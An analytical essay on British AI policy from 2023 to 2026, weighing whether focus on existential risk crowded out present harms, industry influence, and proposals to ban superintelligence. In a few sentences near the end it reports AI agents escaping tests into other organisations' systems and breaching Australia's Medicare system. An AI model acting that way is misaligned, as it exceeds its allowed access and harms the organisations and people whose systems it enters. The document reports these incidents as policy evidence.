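On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals published an open letter to Sunak. Amnesty International, Mozilla and several international union federations signed it. The campaign group Connected by Data coordinated the letter with the Open Rights Group and the Trades Union Congress (TUC), and describes it in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023).

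The signatories thought the summit was "overly focused on speculation" about remote existential risks. They wrote about people losing their jobs because of an algorithm, lenders profiling applicants by identity or postcode, biometric surveillance, and discredited predictive policing. They also complained that a few large companies were squeezing out small businesses and artists.

Much of the letter was about who had been invited. The signatories wanted the communities most exposed to AI to have an equal place in the discussions, and the TUC's Kate Bell said unions had been denied proper representation. The signatories objected to Sunak's priorities, but they did not claim that a government had to choose between present harms and future risks. They argued that dealing with present harms would "lay the foundations for managing future risks".

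Some groups made more specific demands. As the summit opened, the free expression group ARTICLE 19 published *UK AI safety must start with protecting human rights at home*, which called on the government to halt and roll back mass surveillance.

The argument returned in May 2026, when the linguist Emily Bender told the BBC that AI companies were in effect saying "look over here" while people ignored environmental destruction and the exploitation of workers (Tech Policy Lab, *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says*, 2026). After Coxon's resignation in September, the science writer Philip Ball called for urgent laws on fraud, AI-generated child abuse images, breaches of artists' copyright and political deepfakes (*Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, 2026). He cited the science policy researcher Jack Stilgoe, who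 thinks talk of existential threats may create a smokescreen for such dangers, whether or not anyone intends it to.

In November a group of rights organisations wrote to Burnham about his government's "continued failure" to regulate AI on the basis of human rights (Open Rights Group, *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation*, 2026). They complained that ministers were treating AI as a major priority while overlooking its effects on people's rights, but they did not blame attention to existential risk.

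Other critics of the industry reject the choice between addressing present harms and addressing existential risk. Evan Greer, the director of an American digital rights group, wanted strict regulation that would hold companies accountable for harm they had already done and prevent future harm (Fight for the Future's *Don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026)).

### Where the extra time comes from

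Breese describes British legislators as caught between "two competing priorities", preventing future catastrophe and addressing present harm. But ministers have many other priorities, so they could spend more time on one of these two without spending less on the other.

Suppose a minister spends ten hours a week on AI, and a summit on existential risk adds four hours of work. The table shows four ways the minister could find the extra time.

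| | Growth | Present harms | Existential risk | Total hours on AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the summit | 6 | 3 | 1 | 10 |
| Mostly from present harms | 5 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| From growth | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| From subjects other than AI | 6 | 3 | 5 | 14 |
| From other subjects, with new interest in AI generally | 6 | 4 | 5 | 15 |

Only the first of these changes supports the critics. When the extra hours come from subjects other than AI, the minister still spends three hours a week on present harms, but their share of the time spent on AI falls from 30 to 21 per cent. Someone who counted shares of speeches or news stories about AI would report that present harms had lost attention, although the minister was doing as much about them as before.

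The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, hoped for something like the outcome in the last row. In its September 2026 report, it welcomed AI's greater prominence under Burnham as an opportunity to pursue growth while respecting rights. Its chair, Alex Sobel, was pressing both concerns. Six days after introducing his bill to ban superintelligence, he published the committee's call for a law on present harms. Ministers supported neither the bill nor the proposed law.

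### Hoes and Gilardi's experiments

The best evidence on whether attention to existential risk reduces people's concern about present harms comes from three survey experiments with 10,800 participants, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses before collecting the data, which made it harder to pick out convenient results afterwards.

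Hoes and Gilardi divided participants into four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions on one topic, either AI as an existential risk, its immediate harms, or its benefits. The control group read none. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how large the impact would be.

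The first study, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons. The third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. The table shows the main effects of reading about existential risk.

| What participants rated | Study | Change in rating | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | 1 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
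| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | 1 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

P is the probability of a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually look for a value below 0.05. The adjustment is necessary because the three studies had 69 hypotheses between them, and three or four would be expected to look significant at that threshold by chance even if none was true.

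The existential headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential risk, by 0.28 points, or 7 per cent of the scale's range. If these headlines had distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of immediate harm should have fallen, but seven of the eight changes in the table are increases. In every group of the third study, people also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to do so.

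The exception is the fall of 0.42 in the perceived impact of immediate harms, which only just missed the usual threshold. The fall did not recur in the third study, so Hoes and Gilardi reasonably concluded that there was no consistent evidence of distraction. That conclusion is a little weaker for Britain, because only the second study had British participants. The third study's participants were all American, so it could not show whether the fall had come from the British ones.

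*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a LessWrong post, says the result confirms that concerns about AI seldom displace each other. It also notes that Hoes called existential risk "sci-fi doom" when she announced the paper. She evidently wasn't looking for a result that would please people who worry about that risk.

The experiments do not show how ministers divide their time. Participants could rate every risk at 10, but a minister with a full day has to cancel one meeting to add another. Hoes and Gilardi did make people choose by ranking outcomes in the first two studies, but they tested for distraction using the ratings. Reading five headlines once is also very different from spending five months preparing a summit. Voters seem to have had little to do with Sunak's turn to existential risk, so their steady concern about bias and job losses would not have stopped him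 from neglecting those problems.

Public concern could still matter indirectly. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings about extinction had not led to sustained public mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking about death, and that concern rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. If so, people who want rules for frontier AI would benefit from keeping present harms in the news. Attention surged after Coxon's resignation, ten months after the paper, which suggests that talk of extinction can at least draw interest for a while.

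### Displacement in policy, searches and funding

In late 2023, an AI governance researcher looked for evidence, other than people's opinions, that attention to existential risk was displacing attention to present harms. The researcher said openly that they were closer to the people who worry about existential risk than to their critics, and considered each piece of evidence weak by itself.

President Biden's executive order on AI, issued on the same day as the open letter to Sunak, covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as the dangers of the most powerful models. Joy Buolamwini, the founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, called the order "quite comprehensive". She had argued that talk of hypothetical harms diverts resources and legislative attention.

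The Bletchley summit was less reassuring, because three of its four round tables on risk were about dangers from frontier AI, such as misuse and loss of control, and one was about democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers had said they did not mean to play down bias or job losses, but thought existing international work and national policy could address them better. That is a fair reason to leave a subject off a summit's agenda, provided somebody is dealing with it elsewhere.

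The researcher also used Google searches since January 2022 to estimate how interest in existential risk affected interest in 14 related topics, people and organisations. Ten of the effects were too small to distinguish from zero. Searches for Bender and for the Algorithmic Justice League seemed to rise with interest in existential risk, while searches for "AI ethics" and "copyright" seemed to fall. These estimates depend on no unmeasured event having affected both kinds of search, an assumption the researcher admitted was unrealistic. For example, a new model could make people worry about both extinction and artists' rights in the same week.

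Funding for work on present harms also held up. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much per year as its 2021 grant. On 1 November ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on current harms. But foundations can take months to decide on grants, so a change in their priorities in spring 2023 might not have shown up by then.

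AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group based in Berlin, disagrees about how money is distributed, citing $336 million that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy has directed to AI safety research and the UK's Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems do what people intend. This funding shows that existential risk has rich supporters. To show that it crowds out present harms, AlgorithmWatch would also need evidence that the money would otherwise have gone to work on discrimination or surveillance. A foundation set on preventing catastrophe might well have spent it on pandemics instead.

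Displacement is more plausible inside a government department, where a fixed budget has to cover all the work. The clearest British example from 2023 is the taskforce's £100 million, which Sunak redirected from economic projects to safety. This resembles the row of the table where the extra hours come from work on growth.

### The Online Safety Act

The Online Safety Act became law on 26 October 2023, the same day as Sunak's speech on extreme risks. The Act requires social media companies and search engines to deal with illegal content and protect children, and lets the regulator, Ofcom, fine them. Most of the Act is not about AI, but it made sharing sexual deepfakes of people without their consent a crime in England and Wales.

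What happened that day is only weak evidence that a government can deal with both kinds of risk. Ministers published the white paper behind the Act in April 2019 and introduced the bill in March 2022, so Sunak's interest in existential risk overlapped with only the last five months of a process that took four and a half years. By the time that interest began, the bill had parliamentary time, a team of officials and the support of children's charities, so dropping it would have been harder than finishing it.

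The Act rules out an extreme version of the argument, in which concern about extinction halts all the government's other work on technology. But it is not evidence about measures that officials might otherwise have started in the summer of 2023. Those would have reached Parliament in 2024 or later, if at all, and ideas that nobody had time to develop leave almost no trace in the public record.

Measures against present harms can also shrink for other reasons. In November 2022, after complaints about free speech, ministers removed the bill's duties on content that was legal but harmful to adults. They announced the change two days before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

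### When protections were weakened

If attention to existential risk crowds out present harms, present harms should get less attention when ministers take up existential risk and more when ministers lose interest in it. The years from 2022 to 2026 allow a rough test, and the results mostly contradict the critics' prediction.

In July 2022, before Sunak turned his attention to existential risk, ministers introduced a data protection bill to reduce the burden on business. It would have weakened people's protection against decisions made entirely by computers, such as automatic refusals of credit. The bill ran out of time before the 2024 election, but Starmer's government passed a similar change in 2025, when ministers were paying little attention to existential risk.

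AISI's work on bias followed the same pattern. The institute presented such work at Bletchley, when interest in existential risk was at its height, and Kyle dropped it only in February 2025, after interest had fallen. In the written statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), he began with the government's plan for "a new era of prosperity and wealth creation" and explained the institute's new name by citing national security and the need to protect citizens from crime. Growth and security seem to have displaced the work on bias at about the same time as they displaced ministers' interest in existential risk.

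Parliament behaved more as the critics would expect. The Joint Committee on Human Rights opened its inquiry in July 2025, after attention to existential risk had fallen, and held ten evidence sessions. But a committee's time is separate from ministers' time, and witnesses criticised the government. According to Computer Weekly's *UK’s ‘deregulatory’ AI approach won’t protect human rights*, they warned that its "deregulatory" approach would fail to deal with harms that AI can spread very widely.

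The evidence from autumn 2026 is less clear. The government's reply to the committee was due on 14 November. Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* notes that the deadline passed with no commitments, and the reply came six days late. The officials responsible may have been busy with Burnham's AI announcements, but governments often answer committees late, and six days is a short delay.

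According to the reply, ministers were still relying on existing regulators, as Sunak's ministers had in March 2023. The government's position on present harms has therefore stayed much the same through two surges of interest in existential risk and the lull between them. Sunak's ministers might have changed it in late 2023 if they had not been occupied with the Bletchley summit, but Starmer's ministers had two years without that distraction and did not change it either.

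In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, written after Burnham took over, the blogger oliritchie was still asking for Labour's promised law on frontier AI. If existential risk had been taking parliamentary time away from discrimination and privacy, that law should have passed by now. Campaigners on discrimination and privacy have not got their bill either.

### Would the same tools help with both?

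People who think the two concerns reinforce each other often argue that addressing either one requires testing AI systems, making companies report incidents, and giving independent experts access to what the companies know. Two of the four guardrails that the Prime Minister's Office published in November 2026 cover reporting and independent checks, and a regulator could use both powers against discrimination as well as loss of control.

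Some of the human rights committee's proposals fit this description. The committee made 20 recommendations, including a duty on developers to look for and prevent harm (Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI*). It found that developers can currently pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, though those organisations are often less able to spot a danger. A legal duty to examine models before selling them would also give companies more reason to look for dangerous capabilities.

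The tools are less useful when the harm depends on how an organisation uses a system. AISI can test in a laboratory whether a frontier model will help someone to hack a power station. To find out whether an employer's recruitment software discriminates, an investigator needs to know who applied, who was rejected, and what the employer did with the software's scores. The software may be a simple statistical program from a small supplier, in which case access to OpenAI or Anthropic would not help.

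The government draws a similar distinction between AISI's work and existing law. In evidence published by UK Parliament, it says equality and data protection law apply in the same way whether a decision comes from AI or from linear regression, a basic statistical method. AISI's understanding of models complements those laws. Before his promotion, Narayan told MPs that ministers were ensuring "robust regulation at the point of use", according to Westminster Brief. By the government's account, strengthening AISI does little for a rejected job applicant unless the regulators overseeing how AI is used are also strong.

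Incident reporting has a different limitation. Suppose an automated benefits system wrongly refuses 1 claim in 200, or 5,000 in every million. A reporting rule written for escaped agents and major cyberattacks would probably miss these refusals, because no single one looks like an emergency. Even a good report to the government would not restore anyone's benefits. To get them back, people need to know that a computer was involved and have somewhere to appeal. Sobel stressed both points when he introduced the committee's findings in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), and he wanted a single AI regulator with the power to enforce the rules.

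Testing cannot resolve some objections to surveillance. An accurate facial recognition system makes fewer mistakes, but it also tracks people more effectively, and ARTICLE 19 objects to the tracking itself. The committee wants to ban software that claims to read people's emotions. Only a decision about what the state and employers may do can settle such questions.

Spending in 2026 follows the same division. The Budget included money to protect hospitals, schools and councils from cyberattacks, which are a present harm. Attention to the most dangerous models probably helps with present harms, such as hacking, that resemble the feared catastrophe, and does much less for people who suffer discrimination or lose their jobs.

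### Was the gain worth the loss?

If the critics are right that ministers gave up some work on present harms, whether that was a mistake depends on how large the existential risk is. In 2023 the editors of Nature urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a reply in a scientific journal, appeals to the basic risk-management principle that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before we can safely ignore it. So a danger to everyone alive can deserve a minister's time even if it will probably never happen.

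Critics can accept this principle and still think the probability is too low, or that nobody has shown otherwise. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball objects that journalists hardly examined where the predictions of Coxon and his colleague Evan Hubinger came from. The researcher who looked for displacement in 2023 came to think that the argument over distraction was itself a distraction from the question of how large the risks are, because people who agreed on that would have little left to argue about.

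Two ministers who agreed that extinction was by far the worse danger could still disagree about how to use an extra hour or an extra million pounds. AISI already has a large technical staff and new money, while the human rights committee could find no single body that coordinated the regulation of AI. Ten more people might therefore achieve more by working on that coordination than by joining AISI, even if the problems they addressed were smaller. But if AISI's directors are right that nobody has reliable methods for controlling much more capable systems, AISI may still be far too small.

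### What would decide the question

Better records of how ministers and officials spent their time would help more than another survey. Departments already publish lists of ministers' meetings with outside organisations. Someone could sort every meeting about AI since January 2023 by subject and count the meetings about discrimination, work and privacy. If there was crowding out, the number of these meetings, not just their share, would fall after May 2023 and September 2026, and would fall more than the number of meetings on unrelated subjects. A recovery in 2024 and 2025 would strengthen the case for crowding out.

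Meetings with outsiders are only part of a minister's week, so the count would need support from staffing records. These could show where the civil servants who organised the Bletchley summit in about five months had worked before. If many of them left teams working on biased algorithms or workers' rights, and those teams then missed deadlines, the critics would have the evidence they lack. If most came from trade promotion or were new recruits, the summit probably took little away from work on present harms.

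## Was the shift industry-led, exaggerated or too weak?

Some critics think AI companies and rich donors steered the British government towards focusing on existential risk. Ministers' diaries would show whom they listened to. Other critics think the danger is speculative and that ministers frightened people for no good reason. Campaigners for a ban on superintelligence think the danger is real and that ministers have hardly acted on it.

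These criticisms cannot all be fully right. If loss of control is a fantasy, Britain does not need a law to prevent it, so the government cannot have both invented the danger and done far too little about it. But someone who thinks Burnham's warning is nonsense can still accuse him of not acting as if he believed it. The criticism that industry led the shift is compatible with either of the others, because a company might want ministers to be frightened but not to pass laws.

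### Access, interest and effect

In 2023 Politico published Laurie Clarke's *How Silicon Valley Doomers are Shaping Rishi Sunak's AI Plans*. "Doomer" is a mocking name for someone who expects AI to destroy humanity. The AI Now Institute later cited the article in arguing that worries about existential risk had often drawn attention away from the harm that companies' control of AI was already doing. On 31 October, the day before the Bletchley summit, the Guardian published *How the UK's emphasis on apocalyptic AI risk helps business*. Calli Schroeder, a lawyer at the American privacy group EPIC, told the newspaper that officials had listened too much to technology leaders and had come to see consumer protection and innovation as in conflict (EPIC, 2023).

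In the two headlines, "shaping" implies that outsiders changed what the government did, while "helps" implies only that businesses gained from it. Companies can gain from a policy they did not cause. To show that companies shaped policy, a critic needs evidence that they reached ministers (access), that they stood to gain from talk of distant risks (interest), and that ministers would otherwise have done something else (effect).

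Hardly anyone disputes that AI company heads had access to Sunak and Burnham. Sunak met three of them in May 2023. Burnham spoke to two in November 2026 and, according to Self, was due to speak to Sam Altman of OpenAI within days. Sunak also interviewed Elon Musk in public at the end of the Bletchley summit, and GZERO Media's *OK, Doomer* (2023) describes Musk as the week's biggest celebrity draw. The TUC, by contrast, complained that unions had no proper representation.

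It is less clear whether AI companies benefit from talk of extinction. It makes their products sound powerful, and it may distract regulators from complaints about privacy or copyright. It can also justify rules that only large companies can afford to follow. But it frightens customers and makes governments more likely to restrict the products.

AI companies disagreed about whether talk of existential risk was good for them, so the industry was not united in wanting ministers to discuss extinction. Nick Clegg of Meta complained that such talk was putting people off AI. On 25 October 2023, a panel of experts at the Royal Society objected to the recent emphasis on existential risk. Computer Weekly quotes Ben Brooks, head of policy at the AI company Stability AI, among them. Sunak gave his speech on extreme risks in the same building the next day.

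Critics also suspect donors of driving the shift. In Fortune (2025), one critic names Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker backed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, as "by far" the largest donor to groups that warn about AI. Its spokesperson replied that it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on the risks and also saw enormous potential in the technology. David Sacks, then Donald Trump's adviser on AI, had made a similar accusation. Fortune points out that Sacks has close ties to Silicon Valley investors, so he had an interest of his own. Open Philanthropy is hardly neutral, given its strong views on extinction, but it does not sell AI models.

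There is less evidence that companies had an effect. The best evidence is Dunn's story that Henry de Zoete arranged for the British government to hear the warning that company executives had given the White House. If the story is accurate, companies helped bring the subject to Sunak, though at his own adviser's request. TIME's account of the May 2023 meeting is evidence against company influence, because in it Sunak surprised his visitors by raising the dangers.

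The companies seem to have had more influence over how the government examined their models than over whether it worried about them. After the government had decided that the risks were serious, officials asked for the models' weights, but the companies refused, and testing stayed voluntary.

### Witnesses with nothing to sell

A warning from an interested party is still some evidence. Suppose a minister thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that advanced AI is seriously dangerous. A company would warn ministers with a probability of 80 per cent if the danger were real and 60 per cent if it were not, because the warning is also good publicity. After hearing it, the minister should raise the estimate only slightly:

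(0.1 × 0.8) ÷ (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.6) ≈ 13 per cent

Suppose instead that the warning comes from an independent scientist, who would have a 70 per cent chance of giving it if the danger were real and a 20 per cent chance if it were not. The same calculation gives a 28 per cent probability that the danger is real. The scientist is no more likely than the company to warn of a real danger, but is much less likely to warn of a false one.

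Sunak heard warnings from people inside and outside the AI companies. According to ITPro Today, hundreds of scientists and executives signed the 2023 statement on extinction. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google before he began his public warnings, and Yoshua Bengio, a university professor. The signatures are not fully independent evidence, since scientists in one field read the same papers and may share the same mistakes. But anyone who thinks the companies invented the worry has to explain why scientists such as Hinton and Bengio share it.

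AISI has nothing to sell either, and the state pays for it. According to ABC News, its annual budget is about eight times the roughly $10 million its American counterpart gets. But AISI depends on the companies for early access to their models, which gives it a reason to be polite to them and might lead it to understate a danger. Even so, its directors told the prime minister in November 2026 that the companies' safety methods have significant limitations.

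### The revolving door

Several people have moved between government and AI companies, and critics see a pattern. StationLM's podcast summary *The UK Government's AI Obsession is a Big Risk w/ Will Dunn* describes Sunak's appearance with Musk as an obvious pitch for a job in Silicon Valley. It also mentions the former chancellor George Osborne, who now works for OpenAI.

| Person | Role in government | Later role | Part in the 2023 turn to existential risk |
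|---|---|---|---|
| Rishi Sunak | Prime minister | Adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft | Made the decision |
| Matt Clifford | Summit organiser, then adviser on growth | Senior job at Anthropic | Ran much of the diplomacy |
| Henry de Zoete | AI adviser in No 10 | Director of AISI | Led the government's approach |
| Nick Clegg | Deputy prime minister until 2015 | Chief lobbyist at Meta | Complained about it |
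| George Osborne | Chancellor until 2016 | OpenAI | None known |

The hope of a later job at a technology company does not explain Sunak's warnings very well. A prime minister who wanted to please Silicon Valley could have promised low taxes and no regulation, which would have pleased more companies than a speech about losing control of their products. The people in the table also joined companies that wanted different things. Clegg's employer disliked the focus on safety, while Clifford's later employer has made safety part of its public image. There is still good reason for strict rules about jobs after office, because a minister who hopes to work for a company may go easy on it.

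The same network was just as useful to the next government, which wanted growth. In *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, the UK government's response to Clifford's recommendations, Starmer wrote that he had commissioned them "within days of our election". The Tony Blair Institute's *Governing in the Age of AI*, written by a politician and the leader of a technology company, argued that the state had "a bias towards caution" and that failing to modernise was more dangerous than modernising. StationLM names Larry Ellison, the founder of the software company Oracle, as a major funder of the institute. Shearer and Davies warned in 2025 that Labour's plans could strengthen technology monopolies, and proposed independent research and new forms of ownership instead.

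If company influence explains both why Sunak worried about extinction and why Starmer wanted growth, it cannot explain the difference between them. It could explain why neither passed a law that bound frontier developers, whereas the European Union did, as *From Turing to Tomorrow* notes. This criticism is more persuasive than the one in the 2023 headlines, but a shortage of parliamentary time, pressure from Washington or fear of losing access to American models could have had the same result. That fear is arguably a form of company influence too, because a company does not have to lobby a minister who already worries that it might leave.

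### The charge of exaggeration

In October 2023, between Sunak's speech and the summit, *Fearmongering about AI risks holding British business back*, in the i newspaper, argued that missing the AI revolution might be as great a risk as anything the technology could do. In City AM's *Obsessing about the existential risk of god-like AI misses the point*, another critic described a discussion at that autumn's Conservative conference, where one participant said "you have to say it's about life and death" or nobody will come to the table. The critic, who wanted more attention paid to workplaces, thought the summit's organisers had followed this advice.

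The quotation comes only from an unnamed guest at a party conference, and it has no bearing on whether the danger exists. People can use fear to draw attention to a real danger, as fire officers do when they use frightening pictures to persuade people to fit smoke alarms.

The article's claim about business looks wrong in hindsight. None of Sunak's measures stopped a British company from building, buying or selling AI. His white paper's light approach to regulation stayed in place, and about fifteen months after the article was published, the government adopted a plan to spread AI as widely as possible through the economy.

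The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a more serious scientific case in 2024, arguing that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire from records of past fires, and an astronomer can calculate the path of an asteroid, but for an AI catastrophe there are no past cases to count and no theory precise enough to calculate from. A figure such as 10 per cent is therefore an opinion. The following year, in *AI as Normal Technology*, they added that a capable system is not necessarily a powerful one, because people decide how much control to give it and organisations tend to adopt new technology slowly where mistakes are dangerous.

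This argument objects to inferring a risk of extinction from dangers such as fraud, cyberattacks and unsafe products, and to the habit of basing policy on that inference. Someone can accept it and still believe that AI is useful, that it can cause harm, and that those dangers need strict rules.

Several claims often accompany the sceptical case, and the evidence of 2026 has affected them differently:

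| Sceptical claim | Evidence by the end of 2026 | Condition of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Models misbehave only in artificial tests | Agents got out of tests and into other organisations' systems | Much weaker |
| Progress is about to slow down | AISI found that the length of cyber tasks was doubling faster than before | Much weaker |
| AI cannot speed up AI research | AISI's directors reported evidence that it already does | Much weaker |
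| AI will not improve itself without people | AISI's directors called this highly uncertain | Open |
| A loss of control would stay small enough to contain | The summer's incidents did | Not refuted |
| Nobody can put a reliable probability on extinction | The published figures are still personal estimates | Intact |

AISI first estimated the doubling time for cyber tasks at eight months, according to Woollacott, and by February 2026 its estimate had fallen to under five.

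The incidents also spread beyond technology companies. *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that Narayan predicted in October that a major cyberattack on Britain, like a recent one on Australian healthcare, was "likely, if not inevitable". The article links to the Australian prime minister's complaint that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal that its agents had breached Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system.

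Anyone who called Narayan's October warning scaremongering would have been wrong by the end of November. About six weeks after Narayan spoke, the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions took government services offline. It was not a very daring prediction, since attackers target large government departments all the time, and the attack looked like a crime committed with AI tools rather than the work of an escaped agent.

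The longer-term warning is much harder to check. Self quotes the letter from AISI's directors, which concludes that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration "may only become available once it is already under way". If the directors are right, waiting for proof is a bad plan. A sceptic can reasonably answer that this argument would justify alarm about almost anything, because a lack of evidence would never count against it. AISI could answer this by stating in advance what would make it less worried, such as doubling times lengthening for a year, or companies handing more of their research to AI without producing better models any faster.

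Sunak and Burnham both warned of the risk in roughly the terms their scientific advisers used. Sunak called the worst case unlikely, and Burnham read AISI's phrase "highly uncertain" aloud to MPs. Whether the scientists were right is a separate question from whether ministers exaggerated. The accusation of exaggeration fits some of the headlines better than it fits the ministers.

### The case for a binding law or a halt

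Campaigners who think the government is too weak argue that if AI could soon move beyond human control, as ministers themselves say, companies should not be able to refuse the government's measures. Britain tests models only with the companies' consent, and no government has yet signed Burnham's compact.

The campaign group ControlAI published the letter of 11 September 2026 in which MPs and peers supported Alex Sobel's bill. Stan reports that Sobel wanted Burnham to set "a clear framework where superintelligent AI cannot be created". The signatories also asked for "a coalition of the willing" against what they called a national and international security threat. Such a coalition could start without Trump or Xi Jinping, whereas a G20 agreement needs both the United States and China.

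There was a push in both Britain and the United States, and Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, covered bills in both countries. The American bill, proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. After that, advanced systems would need approval before deployment, and some offences would carry up to 20 years in prison. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quotes employees of leading companies who endorsed the bill. One of them, Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, thought the most likely outcome on the current path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity".

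Sanders and Casar's proposed ban would define superintelligence as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability, or one able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The American libertarian magazine Reason objects in *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits they want to ban.

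Sobel's bill faces the same difficulty. A broad definition could cover a program that beats every human at mathematics and does nothing else, while a narrow one might apply only to a system that has already shown it can overpower humanity, when a court order would do little to stop it. Legislators could instead ban something measurable, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power without a licence. They would have to keep lowering the threshold as developers learned to train equally capable models with less computing power.

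The government's main reply is that Britain cannot stop companies in other countries and could lose access to their models if it tried. This is a strong reply to a demand for a halt, because a ban in Britain alone would not affect the most advanced research in California and China. Even a grave danger does not justify a law that would achieve nothing, so Burnham can believe his own warning and oppose Sobel's bill without hypocrisy.

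This argument is weaker against more modest proposals. Parliament could protect whistleblowers at Google DeepMind's London offices without controlling anyone in California. It could also require companies to report serious incidents that affect people in Britain. Liam Byrne's committee listed both among the gaps, and neither obviously depends on the G20.

The companies' statements also complicate the argument about access. Cappelletti reports that Trump's resistance to more government oversight had put him at odds with Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk. If the three want oversight, their companies might accept a British law requiring the testing they already allow, or they might want American rules but resent British ones. Ministers could ask the companies whether they would accept such a law and publish the answers.

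The critics' best argument is that Burnham's timetable is too slow by his own account. In the transcript published by Byrne, he told MPs that, according to all the advice he had received, "the decisive decisions will need to be taken" in this period. Yet he wants to agree the compact in November 2027, more than two doublings away at AISI's current rate. Judging by Burnham's first four months in office, Barker thinks the timetable could shift dramatically.

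Governments that legislate early may also choose a bad definition and then defend it for years. An agreement among the largest economies would do more than a British law if it worked, but Britain has a mixed record of persuading other governments. When Sunak tried to win Joe Biden over to the idea of British leadership on AI regulation in June 2023, he seemed to have "limited success", in the words of Sanchez-Graells. Five months later he got governments to sign the Bletchley Declaration, which bound them to very little.

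A reasonable government in Burnham's position would probably pursue the compact and prepare a law at the same time, so that it had a bill ready if the talks failed or the evidence became more worrying. According to BriefTea's *UK lawmakers urge Andy Burnham to ban superintelligent AI*, ministers said in September that they were exploring future interventions, but without a published draft it is hard to tell whether they were doing so or just waiting.

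### Parties and think tanks in 2026

Opposition parties could have attacked Burnham for scaring people or for doing too little. By early December, no party was clearly identified with either criticism, and on 4 December PoliticsHome published *Where Are The Political Dividing Lines Being Drawn On AI?* (2026).

The clearest disagreements were inside parties or cut across them. John McDonnell, from the left of the Labour Party, and Zac Goldsmith, a former Conservative minister, both signed the letter supporting Sobel's bill. So did Liberal Democrat and Scottish National Party politicians and Arlene Foster, a former first minister of Northern Ireland. On Byrne's committee, Conservative and Liberal Democrat MPs had agreed a report with the Labour majority. The government's most persistent critics on the subject, Sobel and Byrne, are both Labour MPs. All these people were acting as individuals,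 not committing their parties to a position.

The parties were also discussing other issues. Self's report on Burnham's evidence appeared beside links to stories about a Liberal Democrat call to restrict sales of smart glasses and about Kemi Badenoch, the Conservative leader, ordering candidates to back leaving the European Convention on Human Rights and scrapping net zero. Any harm from smart glasses would be a present harm rather than an existential risk. Two headlines are weak evidence, but they suggest that other parties may not adopt a prime minister's priority.

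The Institute for Government, a think tank that studies how well British government works, has focused more on preparation than on the size of the danger. Before the Bletchley summit, Gill and Shepley (2023) argued in *Government – and society – must be ready to adapt to artificial intelligence* that Sunak's international agenda was not enough and that the government should give "much greater attention" to preparing at home. In December 2026 the institute published *Five ways the government needs to be ready for AI disruption* and a podcast, *Is Burnham ready for the rise of AI?*, on what a prime minister could do before "the next AI shock".

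The institute made much the same request of two prime ministers, three years apart, which suggests that it still saw a good deal to do. Its approach does not depend on who is right about extinction. A benefits office that can keep paying people while its computers are down is useful whether a criminal, an escaped AI agent or a careless contractor caused the outage. But even thorough preparation at home would not help much if the worst predictions came true.

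The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, saw an opportunity for Burnham early. On 23 July 2026, a month before OpenAI published its account of the Hugging Face incident, Cavanaugh and Singer (2026) wrote in *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* that he would have to balance domestic priorities against a more difficult international situation. Every new prime minister has a window of some kind, so this was a fairly safe prediction, but they made it before Burnham used his.

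### Who changed position after 2023

In 2023, critics mostly asked why Sunak was talking about extinction instead of jobs, privacy or British business. By autumn 2026, critics were more likely to accept the subject and ask why the government had no law. In the meantime, AI agents had caused real incidents, and Labour had gone more than two years without introducing a bill it had promised.

Some critics did not change their views. Emily Bender and Philip Ball were still calling talk of extinction a distraction in 2026. The AI Now Institute distrusted the industry both when executives asked for regulation and when they lobbied against it, so the companies' change of tone confirmed its view. Rights groups still wanted protection from harms AI was already causing, and by then could add that neither the warnings nor the growth plan had given them that protection.

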